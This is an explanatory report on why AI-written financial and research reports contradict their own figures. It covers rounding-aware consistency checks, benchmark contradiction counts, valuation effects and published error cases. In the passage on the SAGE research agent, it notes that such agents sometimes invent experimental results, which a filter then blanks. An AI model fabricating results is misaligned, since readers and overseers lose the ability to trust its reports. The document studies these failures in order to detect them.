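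A negative d means rounding to the left of the decimal point, so 5,000 with d = −3 is rounded to the nearest thousand and covers 4,500 to 5,500. To check a sum, the software adds the lower ends of the intervals, then the upper ends, and checks whether the resulting interval overlaps that of the printed total. In Warren's example, debtors and cash together lie between 57.40 and 57.60, and the printed total lies between 57.55 and 57.65. The intervals overlap, so the software raises no error.

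The intervals include both ends because companies differ in how they round an exact half. The specification also has a mode for companies that truncate, dropping the extra digits instead of rounding to the nearest value. In that mode, 5,000 covers everything from 5,000 up to, but not including, 6,000. With truncation, the implied growth in the invented report would lie between 9.05% and 9.23%, barely different from the result with rounding.

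If a filing gives the same figure twice at different precisions, Calculations 1.1 uses only the values compatible with both. For example, 5,000 to the nearest thousand and 5,500 to the nearest hundred together leave 5,450 to 5,500. The same idea is useful in ordinary reports, where figures that pass every check separately can still be inconsistent with each other. Suppose a report gives revenue as $0.2 billion, a profit of $30 million as an 18% margin, and capital spending of $24 million as 10% of revenue. Allowing for rounding, the profit figures imply revenue of $159 million to $174 million, and the spending figures imply $224 million to $258 million. Both ranges include values that round to $0.2 billion, but the ranges don't overlap.

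Allowing for rounding makes a large difference. Ramanan (2024), in *Calculations 1.1*, applied the old and new rules to 3,080 European company reports for 2022. Flagged inconsistencies fell from 17,585 (nearly six per report) to 2,696 (fewer than one). Most of the old flags were therefore false alarms, which can lead people to ignore a checker. In a few reports the number rose, typically because the new rules also check figures that appear twice with incompatible values, which the old rules skipped.

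XBRL International's board unanimously approved the Calculations 1.1 specification in February 2023 (XBRL International, *Calc 1.1 reaches Recommended Status*, 2023). The current version dates from February 2024 (XBRL International, *Calculations 1.1*, 2024).

Calculations 1.1 can't check the invented report's growth rate because it covers only sums of different items. Ramanan and Warren note in their guide to adopting it that it doesn't support calculations across periods. It doesn't cover margins either, because they are ratios. But Warren's principle applies to any formula, so the CAGR range above follows from it directly. The principle is harder to apply to an ordinary report. An XBRL tag records how precisely the company reported a number, but without one the reader has to infer this from the digits. In the invented table, neighbouring values such as 218 and 284 show that "$200 million"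 isn't rounded to the nearest ten million, and even if it were, growth would be at most 10.1%.

Ramanan and Warren also warn of false alarms when a filing has enough figures to trigger a check but not enough to complete it, and they advise regulators not to make a clean result a condition for filing. In a report, a table that lists a company's three largest segments above a total for all five would cause the same problem.

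### Precedents in published research

Psychologists began recomputing printed results on a large scale well before language models wrote reports. They often test whether an effect is real by calculating a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no effect. By convention, a p-value below .05 counts as statistically significant. Their papers usually also print the test statistic and its degrees of freedom, a number related to sample size. These two numbers determine the p-value, so a reader can recalculate it, much as they could recalculate a CAGR from two revenues and the number of years between them.

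A program called statcheck automatically extracts the results from an article's text, recalculates each p-value and compares it with the printed one, allowing for rounding. For instance, it accepts a printed "p < .05" for a test statistic of 2.0 with 28 degrees of freedom, even though exactly 2.0 gives a p-value of .055. The 2.0 could have been rounded from anything between 1.95 and 2.05, so the p-value could be anywhere from .0498 to .0613.

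Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, ran statcheck, a program that recalculates p-values, on 30,717 articles from eight journals. It could read 258,105 results, in 16,695 of the articles. Of those 16,695 articles, 49.6% contained at least one inconsistent p-value, and 12.9% contained one whose recalculated value fell on the other side of .05, which could have changed the article's conclusion. Of the individual p-values, 9.7% were inconsistent and 1.4% crossed .05 when recalculated.

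The median article had 11 results. If each result had an independent 9.7% chance of containing an error, about two thirds of articles with 11 results would have at least one. The actual share for all articles was lower, which suggests that errors cluster, with some authors making several and others none. The number of results still mattered. The *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* had one of the lowest error rates per result, 9.0%, but the highest share of articles with at least one error, 57.6%, because its articles had so many results.

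Recalculation also changed the significance of 1.56% of results printed as significant, compared with 0.97% of those printed as non-significant. Nuijten and colleagues couldn't determine the cause of this difference. Researchers may have rounded in their own favour or checked welcome results less carefully, or journals may have been more willing to publish papers whose errors made a result significant.

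In 49 articles that researchers had also examined by hand, statcheck could read only 67.5% of the results, mainly because it expects a fixed format and doesn't read tables. This would be a much bigger problem in a financial report, where the forecast is a table. Of the results it read, statcheck flagged 7.2% as inconsistent, whereas the researchers had found 4.3% of theirs to be inconsistent. Part of the difference came from p-values that authors had adjusted because they ran many tests. Statcheck doesn't recognise these adjustments, just as a program that divides operating profit by revenue wouldn't recognise an adjusted margin.

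Some journals now run statcheck before publication. *Implementing statcheck during peer review is related to a steep decline* (2024) compared more than 7,000 articles from two journals that had adopted statcheck and two similar journals that had not. Inconsistencies fell considerably faster in the journals that adopted it. The journals weren't assigned at random, so other changes at the adopting journals may have contributed.

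The GRIM (granularity-related inconsistency of means) test needs even less information. It uses the fact that an average of whole numbers can take only certain values. *Tools of the data detective* gives the example of 25 people who rate their mood from 1 to 7, with a reported mean of 6.98. The ratings must add up to a whole number. A total of 174 gives a mean of 6.96 and 175 gives 7.00, so 6.98 is impossible.

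Nick Brown and James Heathers introduced the method in *The GRIM Test*. They examined 260 psychology articles, of which only 71 had suitable data. Of these, 36 appeared to contain at least one impossible mean, and 16 appeared to contain several. For means printed to two decimal places, the test works only with samples below 100, because with larger ones every two-decimal value is possible.

Business reports contain small counts too. If a report states that a company kept 95% of its 12 major customers, the number is wrong, because keeping 11 would be 92% and keeping all 12 would be 100%. The test doesn't apply if "95%" refers to revenue from those customers, so the checker must first establish what the percentage measures.

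GRIM became widely known through four papers on pizza buffets from Cornell University's Food and Brand Lab. *Statistical heartburn* tested the papers' means and standard deviations, accepting rounding in either direction where a value ended in an exact half, as Calculations 1.1 does. It found many impossible means. A later analysis of the raw data showed that in many cases the printed sample size was wrong, so a checker who had corrected only the means would have changed the wrong number.

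## How contradictions arise and how often they are found

A report agent can create a contradiction by producing the same figure in two different ways, or by changing one copy of a figure and not the others. Readers can rarely tell from the finished report which happened. If the text states a growth rate of 12% but the table beside it implies 9%, the agent may have lost track of the table, copied the rate from a website or skipped the calculation. Researchers have observed some causes directly in agents' logs and drafts, and have inferred others from how agents work.

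### Sections written with partial memory

A language model can take account of an earlier section only if its input contains that section or information about it. TVIR's writer receives only outlines and summaries of the sections before its own. If section two gives revenue growth of 9.2% a year but its summary reads "revenue grows steadily to 2030", the writer has no record of the 9.2% when it writes the valuation. It might find the same rate in its research notes, find a different one, or generate a plausible number.

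An agent that wrote all its sections at the same time would have even less information for each one, because the others would not exist yet. The sections would have only the outline and the notes in common.

Ma and colleagues' results fit this explanation but don't establish it. Their agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 76.2 out of 100 for consistency, while Anthropic's own product scored 84.0 with the same model and web search. The gap can't come from the model, but it could come from differences in the systems' tools, their use of charts or the amount of material they gather. Ma and colleagues say several strong systems probably do poorly on consistency because longer, more detailed reports are harder to keep consistent, but they don't test this.

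Ablation experiments on 20 tasks removed the research notes, the image search and the chart generator one at a time to see what each contributed. None of these removals changed the information the writer received about earlier sections. Partial memory is therefore a plausible cause of the contradictions, but nobody has isolated its effect in this system. A direct test would give the writer the full text of the earlier sections and count the contradictions again.

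Better evidence on length comes from fiction. In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave models 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. An automatic checker picked out passages likely to conflict, compared them in pairs, and quoted the text behind each contradiction it found. The number of contradictions rose roughly in line with length, with a correlation of 0.97 for one DeepSeek model and 0.48 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most of the errors concerned the timeline of events or factual details such as quantities, and a financial report consists largely of dates and quantities.

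Longer stories don't always contain more contradictions, however. GPT-5 wrote some of the longest stories, averaging 9,050 words, with only 0.09 contradictions per story. MiniMax-M1 averaged 1,442 words and 0.38 contradictions, about thirty times as many per word. Systems that plan and write in several steps weren't unusually consistent. Two of them, SuperWriter and DOME, had 0.67 and 1.03 contradictions per 10,000 words, compared with 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on its own.

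In tests on two small Qwen models, Li and colleagues also found that contradictions tended to occur where the model was less certain of its next word, that is, where it spread its probability over more candidates. A model may be similarly uncertain about the digits when it has to supply a growth rate missing from its input, but this is a guess, because the experiment used stories rather than financial text.

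### Sources that disagree

Research firms often define the same market differently, so one might estimate its size at $5 billion and another at $6.5 billion. If an agent uses the first estimate in its industry section and the second in its forecast, a 4% market share is worth $200 million in one place and $260 million in the other. A reader who follows the citations will find a real source for each estimate.

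In TVIR, numbers can enter a report at three stages. The planner searches the web and writes notes for each section, the chart generator searches separately for the data behind each chart, and the writer can then search again. The chart generator checks its data for consistency across sources, but it finishes before the writer starts, so it can't check anything the writer finds. A chart and the paragraph below it could therefore use different estimates of the same market.

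Official documents can also give more than one value for the same figure. Luo and colleagues restricted their agents to company documents such as filings, earnings releases and call transcripts, but still had to instruct them to prioritize filings and official releases when sources conflicted.

An agent can also get two correct but conflicting numbers from a single document if it changes how it defines a measure. *FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was asked how significant the Resource Industries segment was to Caterpillar. The agent divided the segment's revenue by the company's total revenue and got 19.1%. The expected answer, 17.5%, used the combined revenue of the reportable segments as the denominator. The agent had already retrieved both denominators. In a long report, it could easily have used one in the overview and the other in the segment analysis,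 and called both results the segment's share of revenue.

An investment practitioner who read memos for Luo and colleagues found similar mistakes. Agents swapped adjacent rows in a table of management forecasts, or confused operating cash flow with free cash flow. Free cash flow is operating cash flow minus spending on items such as buildings and machinery, so the two can differ by billions of dollars. If an agent confuses them in one section but not another, the report will give two different values under the same name.

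Guan and colleagues also classified 190 wrong answers that agents had given to questions about company finances, using the earliest mistake in each agent's log. In 145 cases (76%), the evidence was missing, wrong or didn't support the answer. Another 32 involved a wrong definition, formula or interpretation. Eight mixed incompatible entities, units or measures, three used the wrong period, and two had arithmetic or sign errors. A language model assigned each category in a single call and no human checked its labels, so the exact shares are uncertain, but labelling errors are unlikely to explain the gap between 145 sourcing mistakes and two arithmetic or sign errors.

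These were answers to single questions, so most of them had nothing to contradict. The logs show that agents often use the wrong source, but it is an inference that this leads to contradictory reports.

### Rates written without a calculation

When a model writes a growth rate without calculating it, the rate might come from a source, the user's request or wording common in such reports. If the model builds the forecast table separately, nothing ensures that the rate matches the table.

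Proving that this caused a particular contradiction would require checking the agent's log to see whether it ran a calculation before writing the rate. Guan and colleagues had such logs and found that even a correct calculation can be followed by an incorrect sentence. One agent, asked how Citibank's pension expense would respond to lower interest rates, calculated that −27 + 21 = −6 and then reported an increase of $6 million. Another found that 43.3% of Apple's lease obligations fell due after more than five years and called this the majority. The Apple answer contradicts itself, and the Citibank answer would too in any report that included the calculation.

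Growth rates that an agent wrote without calculating them are harder to identify. Company documents contradicted 1,063 claims in Luo and colleagues' memos, and 155 of these were incorrect growth calculations. Codex and Claude, which worked through command-line tools, made 25 and 49 of these errors, while DeepSeek and Qwen, which wrote each memo in a single pass, made 25 and 56. These counts don't confirm that agents made the errors mainly because they had no way to run a calculation. That explanation is still reasonable, since Codex and Claude may not have used their tools for these rates, and the four agents also run on different models.

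### Edits that change only one copy

Suppose a user reads a draft and asks the agent to lower its growth assumption from 12% to 9%. The agent rewrites the assumptions section, but the summary, the forecast table and the target price still depend on 12%. If the rate appears in ten places and the agent changes only one, the new figure conflicts with the other nine. Changing nine and missing one also leaves nine conflicting pairs, though the one outdated figure is much harder to spot.

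The clearest evidence for this cause comes from a filter that automatically edits AI-written scientific papers. *One Reflection Is Not Enough* (Ma, Chu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SAGE, an agent that designs experiments, runs them and writes up the results. Agents of this kind sometimes invent results, so SAGE has two safeguards. Before drafting, it gives the model a list of the measured numbers that may appear in tables. After drafting, a filter checks every number in the tables against the record of measured values, allowing a 1% difference for rounding, and replaces any it can't verify with dashes, but it doesn't change the prose.

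The team redrafted SAGE's papers with these safeguards on, and an AI reviewer graded eight of them by the standards of a major conference. All eight had blank or degraded tables. The main defects included numbers in the prose that contradicted the blanked cells and experiments that were too narrow. The papers averaged 2.25 out of 10, but versions written without the safeguards had also scored only 2 or 3, so the filter did not cause the weakness. On one biology topic, the team attributes SAGE's lower score for honest reporting to poor coordination between the writer and the filter.

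*One Reflection Is Not Enough* therefore demonstrates the cause, although it doesn't count how many numbers in the prose were left without support. It is debatable whether each case is a contradiction between two figures, because a row of dashes isn't a figure, but in each one the paper withdraws a number in one place and relies on it in another.

A blank cell also removes a number that a checker needs. Suppose the same kind of filter replaced the 2030 revenue in the invented company's forecast table with dashes. The contradiction would remain, but a reader could no longer use the endpoints to calculate that revenue grows only 9.2% a year, rather than the 12% still stated in the assumptions section.

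Ordinary revisions to financial reports, such as a user's change to one assumption, probably cause contradictions. This is a small inference, since any edit that updates the table but not the prose leaves the two inconsistent.

### How many contradictions judges find

Ma and colleagues tested nine systems on 100 research tasks, half in Chinese and half in English, in ten fields including finance and business. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, listed the contradictions in each report, and a fixed scale converted the count into a score. A report with no contradictions gets 10 points. One or two contradictions reduce the score to 9, three or four to 8, and so on down to 3 for 13 or 14, 2 for 15 to 17, and 1 for 18 or more. Multiplying by ten and averaging over the tasks gives a score out of 100.

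The average scores can be converted into approximate numbers of contradictions. A report with fewer than 15 contradictions that loses k points has either 2k − 1 or 2k of them. An average score of 84.0 means an average loss of 1.6 points, or between 2.2 and 3.2 contradictions per report. The table applies this conversion to all nine systems, assuming that few reports had 15 or more contradictions. Its last column gives the judge's separate score for depth and breadth of analysis.

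| System | Consistency score | Contradictions per report | Depth and breadth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus 1.6 | 92.4 | 0.8 to 1.5 | 62.8 |
| Grok 4.1 Thinking DeepSearch | 89.2 | 1.2 to 2.2 | 57.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Deep Research | 88.5 | 1.3 to 2.3 | 63.9 |
| Genspark Deep Research | 84.6 | 2.1 to 3.1 | 70.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with search | 84.0 | 2.2 to 3.2 | 70.5 |
| TVIR-Agent (Qwen3-Max) | 83.0 | 2.4 to 3.4 | 67.5 |
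| Perplexity Deep Research | 80.9 | 2.8 to 3.8 | 70.6 |
| TVIR-Agent (GLM-4.7) | 80.2 | 3.0 to 4.0 | 68.2 |
| TVIR-Agent (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 76.2 | 3.8 to 4.8 | 72.2 |

Even a score of 92.4 corresponds to roughly one contradiction per report. Users would care whether Manus made about one in most of its reports or several in a minority of them, but the average doesn't show which.

The three most consistent systems have the three lowest scores for depth and breadth, and the least consistent has the highest. This supports the idea that reports with more analysis contain more claims that can contradict each other. The consistency score is not adjusted for length, so a system can improve its score by writing less. With only nine systems, the pattern could also have other explanations.

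Small differences between systems mean little. Ma and colleagues had the judge score everything three times, and the consistency scores had standard deviations of up to 1.4 points, more than the gap between Genspark and Claude. A larger uncertainty is whether the judge found the right contradictions. Human annotators agreed with its preferences between reports 70% of the time, but that figure combines five measures of the text. It doesn't show how many contradictions the judge missed or how many it flagged wrongly, so the true counts could be higher or lower.

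The counts also include contradictions that don't involve numbers. Ma and colleagues don't give a separate consistency score for finance. Finance and business was the second hardest of the ten fields by overall score, but that score depends partly on charts and images.

Results from one kind of document don't carry over easily to another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was included in both this test and *Lost in Stories*, where it averaged 0.37 contradictions in stories of about 8,900 words. In research reports it made between 2.2 and 3.2. Much of the gap could be because the two judges followed different instructions, or because writing a story doesn't require reconciling figures from a dozen websites.

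### Comparison with professional analysts

Haque and colleagues compared AI reports with human ones. They collected 100 professional reports from two research firms on 25 large US companies in information technology, financials and health care. These came out before the companies announced results for the first two quarters of fiscal 2025. Four agents then wrote reports on the same companies and quarters, with closely matched dates. To make the comparison fairer, Haque and colleagues gave the agents detailed criteria drawn from the professional reports.

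GPT-5 graded each report's coherence as 1 (poor), 2 (fair), 3 (good) or 4 (excellent). Reports by OpenAI's agent averaged 2.1, those by Gemini and Perplexity 2.2, and those by Grok 1.8. Reports by analysts at one of the firms averaged 3.0. These grades are indirect evidence about conflicting growth rates, because coherence covers logical flow and cross-references as well as consistency among figures. A badly organised report could get a low grade without containing any contradictions.

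The analysts did better on some measures, but their score for the quality of their assumptions was 1.91, slightly below Gemini's 2.00. This score reflects whether a report's assumptions are explicit, specific and consistent with its analysis. A report that never states its growth assumption can't contradict its own forecast table on that point, but it also gives the reader less to check.

All these grades depend on the judge. Haque and colleagues tested three models against eight human experts, using AI reports on eight companies. They compared grades across pairs of reports and counted how often each model matched the humans. GPT-5 matched in 80% of cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 54% and Claude Sonnet 4 in 31%, so they chose GPT-5. These figures combine all four qualities that the judges graded, so agreement on coherence alone could have been higher or lower. A team that picked a judge without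 such a test could have reported quite different results.

People also leave contradictions in important documents, including the European company filings and psychology articles described earlier. The error counts for those documents can't be compared with the one to five contradictions per AI report, because they cover only certain kinds of arithmetic and exclude conflicts in the text. The comparison by Haque and colleagues is more useful because the same judge read both groups, and the analysts scored 0.8 to 1.2 grades higher.

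Both this comparison and Ma and colleagues' test used systems from 2025. *FinResearchBench II* (Luan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 1,040 more recent financial reports, in which ten products answered 104 questions that real users had asked in February and March 2026. The products met between 22% and 59% of the criteria. These covered comprehensiveness, insight, instruction following and readability, so the pass rates don't measure how often the reports contradicted themselves.

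Luan and colleagues' method shows how difficult it is to grade such reports reliably. They generated 14,450 yes-or-no criteria and kept only the 26% on which three judge models agreed for all ten reports on the same question. The judges disagreed about at least one report on the remaining criteria, even though they were newer models than those Haque and colleagues used.

### Few wrong claims, many affected memos

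The most detailed error rates for 2026 models come from Luo and colleagues. They studied 30 companies over the 12 quarters from 2023 through 2025, and had four agents each write a memo for every company and quarter. The agents ran on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and qwen3.8-flash, in June and August 2026. Software split the 1,440 memos into 77,272 claims and compared each claim with the official documents the agent had used. It labelled a claim "refuted" only if those documents directly contradicted it.

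Between 1.2% and 1.8% of claims were refuted, depending on the agent, but 37% to 41% of the memos contained at least one refuted claim. If each memo independently had a 40% chance of containing one, someone who read five memos would have about a 92% chance of seeing at least one.

The formula 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ explains most of the difference between the two rates and can also show how much the errors cluster. The fourth column below gives the share of memos that would have contained a refuted claim if every claim had the same independent chance of being wrong.

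| Agent | Claims per memo | Claims refuted | Memos affected, if errors were independent | Memos actually affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5.5) | 63.2 | 1.77% | 68% | 37% |
| Claude | 49.8 | 1.28% | 47% | 41% |
| DeepSeek | 48.4 | 1.17% | 43% | 40% |
| Qwen | 53.3 | 1.19% | 47% | 41% |

The formula comes within seven percentage points for three of the agents but is far too high for Codex, because Codex concentrated its errors in fewer memos. Codex memos with any refuted claims had three on average, compared with about one and a half for the other agents, and 25 had six or more. This is partly because Codex repeated itself. A third of its refuted claims were statements that a company hadn't disclosed a figure when it had. In a memo on Home Depot, Codex wrote in three sections that growth in comparable sales was "not disclosed", although the earnings release gave it as 0.8%.

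Codex therefore had the highest share of wrong claims and the lowest share of affected memos. A user who throws away any memo with an error would prefer Codex, while someone who corrects errors one at a time would have more work with it.

The problem gets worse with longer reports or higher error rates. If 4% of figures are wrong and a report contains 31 independent figures, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.96³¹, or 72%. Reducing that chance to 5% for the same 31 figures would require an error rate of about 0.17%, or one figure in 600. Clustering helps a little, as it did for Codex, but an agent that gets 96% of its figures right is still far from producing mostly error-free reports.

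Human reviewers checked 200 claims that the software had labelled as refuted and agreed with 188 of those labels, so false alarms inflate the rates slightly. Luo and colleagues also checked claims labelled as verified, but their paper still has placeholders for the results, so the number of errors the software missed is unknown.

The 37% to 41% figure also measures conflict with company documents, not internal contradiction. The Home Depot memo, which Luo and colleagues print in full, has both problems. It is worse than most, with 7 of its 47 claims refuted, but those seven don't include its internal contradictions.

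The memo's main table gives nine percentage changes, and each agrees with the two values beside it, allowing for rounding. But in the prose, Codex wrote that sales of decor products fell 0.3%, and in the next sentence that "no listed driver declined year over year". It also gave net sales for the quarter as $39.7 billion, then listed sales of $52.8 billion for building materials, $51.8 billion for decor and $48.6 billion for hardlines. These add up to $153.2 billion, nearly four times the company's total for the quarter. They look like full-year figures that Codex placed in a paragraph about one quarter without changing the label.

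The software marked all four of these claims as partially verified because it found support for some of their content in the filings. A reader could have caught both problems without the filings, one by reading two consecutive sentences and the other by adding three numbers.

Across all the memos, recalculating a figure from others in the same table refuted at most one claim per agent, which suggests that tables like Home Depot's are usually internally consistent. But these were short memos about past results, and the prompt prohibited valuations and price targets. They had no five-year forecast that could contradict its growth assumption, and no target price that depended on both. A full equity report has all of these, so the low rate of contradictions in the memos' tables is weak evidence about the rate in a report ten times as long.

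## What a contradiction can do to a financial decision

The invented report's stated growth and margin imply EBITDA of about $88 million in 2030, but its table gives $65 million. Analysts often value a company at a multiple of its EBITDA, based on what investors pay for similar companies. At ten times 2030 EBITDA, the company would be worth about $881 million in that year under the stated assumptions and $650 million under the table, a difference of about $231 million.

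Two contradictions produce that gap, and a reader may find only one. The table below shows the 2030 value for each combination of growth and margin.

| | Margin of 21% (forecast table) | Margin of 25% (assumptions) |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of 9.2% (forecast table) | $650 million | $775 million |
| Growth of 12% (assumptions) | $739 million | $881 million |

Someone who corrects the growth rate to 9.2% but keeps the 25% margin gets $775 million, still 19% more than the forecast table supports.

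At a fixed multiple, value is proportional to final-year EBITDA, so it's easy to work out how large a contradiction must be to matter. Raising growth from 9.2% to 11.3% a year for five years adds 10% to the value, as does raising the margin from 21% to 23.1%. For a supermarket with a 3% margin, an extra 0.3 percentage points would have the same effect, and a reader could easily dismiss a gap that small as rounding.

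Lenders use the same figures. A bank willing to lend three times forecast EBITDA would offer $264 million based on the stated assumptions, but $195 million based on the figures in the table. If the company borrowed the larger amount and then earned $65 million, its debt would be about four times EBITDA, well over the bank's limit.

### Growth that never ends

A discounted cash flow model is especially sensitive to one growth rate. The analyst forecasts cash flow for perhaps five years and then needs a single number, the terminal value, for all the cash that comes later. Let C be the cash flow in the last forecast year, g its constant growth rate from then on, and r the discount rate, which is the yearly return the investor requires. As of the last forecast year, the later cash flows are worth

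C(1 + g)/(1 + r) + C(1 + g)²/(1 + r)² + C(1 + g)³/(1 + r)³ + …

Each term is the one before it multiplied by (1 + g)/(1 + r). As long as g is less than r, the terms shrink and the endless sum has a finite total:

terminal value = C(1 + g) / (r − g).

Suppose a report states perpetual growth of 2.5% in its text but uses 3.5% in its calculation. At a discount rate of 9%, the formula multiplies C by 15.8 with the stated rate and by 18.8 with the rate used, a difference of 19%. Nearly all of this comes from the denominator, which falls from 6.5% to 5.5%. The effect is stronger when the discount rate is closer to the growth rate. The same one-point change raises the terminal value by 30% at a discount rate of 7%, and by 13% at 12%.

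The terminal value is only part of what a company is worth, so the contradiction has a smaller percentage effect on the total. Suppose the invented company generates cash of 28, 30, 33, 37 and 41 million dollars from 2026 to 2030. Discounted at 9%, those five years are worth $129 million today. The terminal value adds $420 million at 2.5% growth or $501 million at 3.5%, so the one-point contradiction raises the total by 15%, from about $550 million to $631 million.

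Now suppose an investor calls a share a "buy" when its estimated value is at least 10% above its price, and the market values the whole company, debt included, at $540 million. The lower estimate is 2% above that value and the higher one is 17% above it, so only the higher one makes the share a buy. If the company owes $150 million more than it has in cash, the gap between the estimates widens to 20%, because its shares are worth $400 million on one estimate and $481 million on the other.

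At a market value of $400 million, both estimates would make the share a buy, and at $600 million neither would. The contradiction changes the advice only if the market value is between roughly $500 million and $573 million. That range isn't unusual, though, because at those prices the company looks fairly valued or slightly cheap, which is when an investor most needs a careful estimate.

Rounding can damage a financial decision as much as a contradiction can. A perpetual growth rate printed as "3%" could be anything from 2.5% to 3.5%, so the implied terminal value can vary by 19%. A recomputation check would correctly find no contradiction anywhere in that range. Printing the rate as "3.0%" would narrow the range to about 2%.

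### How harm can follow

In the simplest case, a reader uses one figure without knowing that the report contains another. A fund manager who reads only the summary sees growth of 12%, while a colleague who builds a spreadsheet from the forecast table uses 9.2%. Both have copied the report correctly, so if they later disagree about the price, they may argue about the company for hours before anyone checks the report for a contradiction.

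A program that reads the report can make the same mistake, and people are less likely to notice. Suppose a fund uses software to extract the revenue growth rate from fifty reports and keep only the companies growing faster than 10%. The invented company passes if the software finds the assumptions section first and fails if it calculates growth from the table. Either way, the output shows a single growth rate, with no sign that the report contained another.

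A reviewer who does find the conflict may lose trust in parts of the report that are correct. Some of that distrust is reasonable. In the investment memos that Luo and colleagues checked, errors clustered in some of the documents written by Codex, so finding one error in those documents suggested there were more. But the reviewer can't tell which other figures to doubt, and may have to recheck all of them or discard the report. Discarding it would also mean losing any sound analysis of competitors or risks.

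### Advice that changes with the summary

Software often has one model shorten a document before another uses it. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, tested how often this changes an investment judgment. They collected 597 documents from companies in the S&P 100, an index of large US firms, for the first three quarters of fiscal 2025, including 300 management discussions of results from quarterly filings and 297 transcripts of calls with investors. In the main comparison, GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, reduced each document to a list of points about 4% as long as the original.

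Two other models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, then read the originals and the summaries and gave the probabilities of a bearish, neutral or bullish view (roughly sell, hold or buy) for each text. Lee and colleagues averaged three readings of each text and recorded a flip whenever the most likely view differed between the original and its summary.

Models can also change their minds about an identical text. To measure this, Lee and colleagues had the models read the originals again.

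| What the model read | Views changed, filings | Views changed, investor calls |
|---|---|---|
| The original again | 7.0% | 5.7% |
| An ordinary AI summary | 31.5% | 24.9% |
| A summary written to keep caveats and comparisons | 21.2% | 22.1% |
| The better of two such summaries, chosen by an agent that checked them against the original | 19.5% | 19.9% |

Rereading therefore explains less than a quarter of the flips that followed ordinary summaries. The 7.0% is an average across two models. *Flippin’ heck* (Klement, 2026), a commentary on the experiment, gives a rereading rate of about 11% for Gemini on the filings, which would put Claude's near 3%. Yet summaries flipped almost as many of Claude's views (29.9%) as of Gemini's (33.0%), so a model that is consistent when it rereads the same text can still change its view after reading a poor summary of it.

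This experiment measured information loss, not contradiction. A summary whose figures were all accurate and consistent could still change the reader's view by leaving something out. Facts that put a headline result in context, such as caveats and comparisons, made up 25% of the facts in the filings but only 9% of those in the summaries. When Lee and colleagues added the missing context back to summaries that had changed the model's view, the model returned to its original view in 37% of cases. When they added the same number of routine or random facts instead, it did so in only 16% to 19%.

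Those results suggest that summarizing a report could hide a contradiction or create an apparent one, though both are inferences. A summary of the invented report might keep the stated 12% and drop the forecast table, which would hide the contradiction but leave the error. If a sound report gives growth of 12% in dollars and 9% in euros, a summary that keeps both rates but drops the currencies would appear to contradict itself.

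Lee and colleagues used models rather than human analysts to make the decisions, and a flipped decision doesn't show which view was better. They offer some evidence on that from a commercial product that forecasts share returns. Forecasts based on their best method correlated with actual returns 8.3% more strongly than forecasts based on the full documents, and 23.8% more strongly than those based on ordinary summaries. Ordinary summaries therefore weakened the correlation by about an eighth compared with the full documents.

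A similar experiment could measure the effect of contradictions directly. It would give models pairs of reports that are identical except for one planted contradiction, and compare how often their views differ within a pair with how often their views change when they reread the same report. Planting the contradiction in the summary of some reports and in a late table of others would also show which copy of a figure the models rely on.

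### Errors that reached clients and boards

Two companies that sell software for financial documents published surveys in 2026 about AI errors that had escaped review. In Workiva's *One in Four Executives Say AI Errors Have Reached External Audiences* (2026), 26% of executives said internal audits had detected AI errors that reached external audiences or board members. Workiva, which sells a reporting and audit platform, surveyed 2,272 finance, risk and sustainability professionals in several regions, including 847 senior executives, plus 367 institutional investors. The survey took place in May, according to FM magazine's *AI errors and poor data quality fuel investor scrutiny*.

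The 26% is a share of executives, not of documents, so an executive whose company sent out one faulty sentence counts the same as one whose company sent out fifty wrong forecasts. It also covers only errors that an internal audit found. The wording is easy to misread, and Lagonsin (2026), in *Executives trust AI despite errors, Workiva survey finds*, reversed the finding by reporting that audits had caught the mistakes before they reached outsiders or the board.

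The other survey has a more striking result but weaker documentation. It comes from Macabacus, which sells tools for building and checking financial models and presentations. *Most finance firms have sent clients an AI-generated error* (Randall, 2026) reports that 62% of respondents believed an AI-generated error had reached a client or an internal decision-maker in the past year, and 38% were confident that none had. These shares add up to 100%, with no separate share for people who didn't know, so some who were unsure may have been counted in the 62%.

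Many respondents were guessing, because they chose an answer to the effect that an error had probably got through unnoticed. It is unclear how many chose it. Randall treats the 46% who did as a share of the 62%, which would be 29% of everyone surveyed and leave about 33% who were sure that an error had reached someone. The wording in Macabacus' *62% of financial services professionals say an AI-generated error has reached a client* could also mean 46% of all respondents, which would leave only 16% who were sure.

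Macabacus describes the survey as covering its 75,000 users, but that is the size of its customer base, and neither its announcement nor Randall's article gives the number of respondents. The respondents all use a product for checking documents, so they may be more alert to errors than other finance staff, or work in places that produce more errors.

Neither company published a separate figure for contradictory numbers. Some AI errors apparently reach clients, so some contradictions plausibly do too, but the results don't show how many. In the Macabacus survey, 85% of respondents spent at least 30 minutes checking AI-generated work before sending it to a client. Among analysts and associates, 43% said AI had made them more confident in their models and presentations, compared with 29% of the more senior staff who typically review that work.

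### Published reports with false information

The closest real case to the invented report is a 44-page report on fraud in customer loyalty schemes, published in late 2025 by the Canadian branch of EY, one of the four largest accounting and consulting firms. *Chasing the Hallucinations*, an investigation by GPTZero, which sells tools for detecting AI text and false citations, found that the report used $200 billion for two different quantities. The executive summary valued the global market for loyalty points at $200 billion and said that 30% to 50% of points go unused. Page 10 gave $200 billion as the value of the unused points alone.

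If unused points are worth $200 billion and make up 30% to 50% of the total, the total must be between $400 billion and $667 billion. If the whole market is worth $200 billion, unused points make up only $60 billion to $100 billion of it, so the two uses of the $200 billion figure conflict. A start-up planning to help people spend their old points could therefore overstate its market by a factor of two to three, depending on which page it read.

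GPTZero also found that the report gave two periods for the same 89% rise in fraud attacks. The report said on page 6 that attacks had risen since 2019, and on page 11 that they had risen between 2018 and 2019. Only the period differed, so a program that searched for different growth rates would have missed the contradiction.

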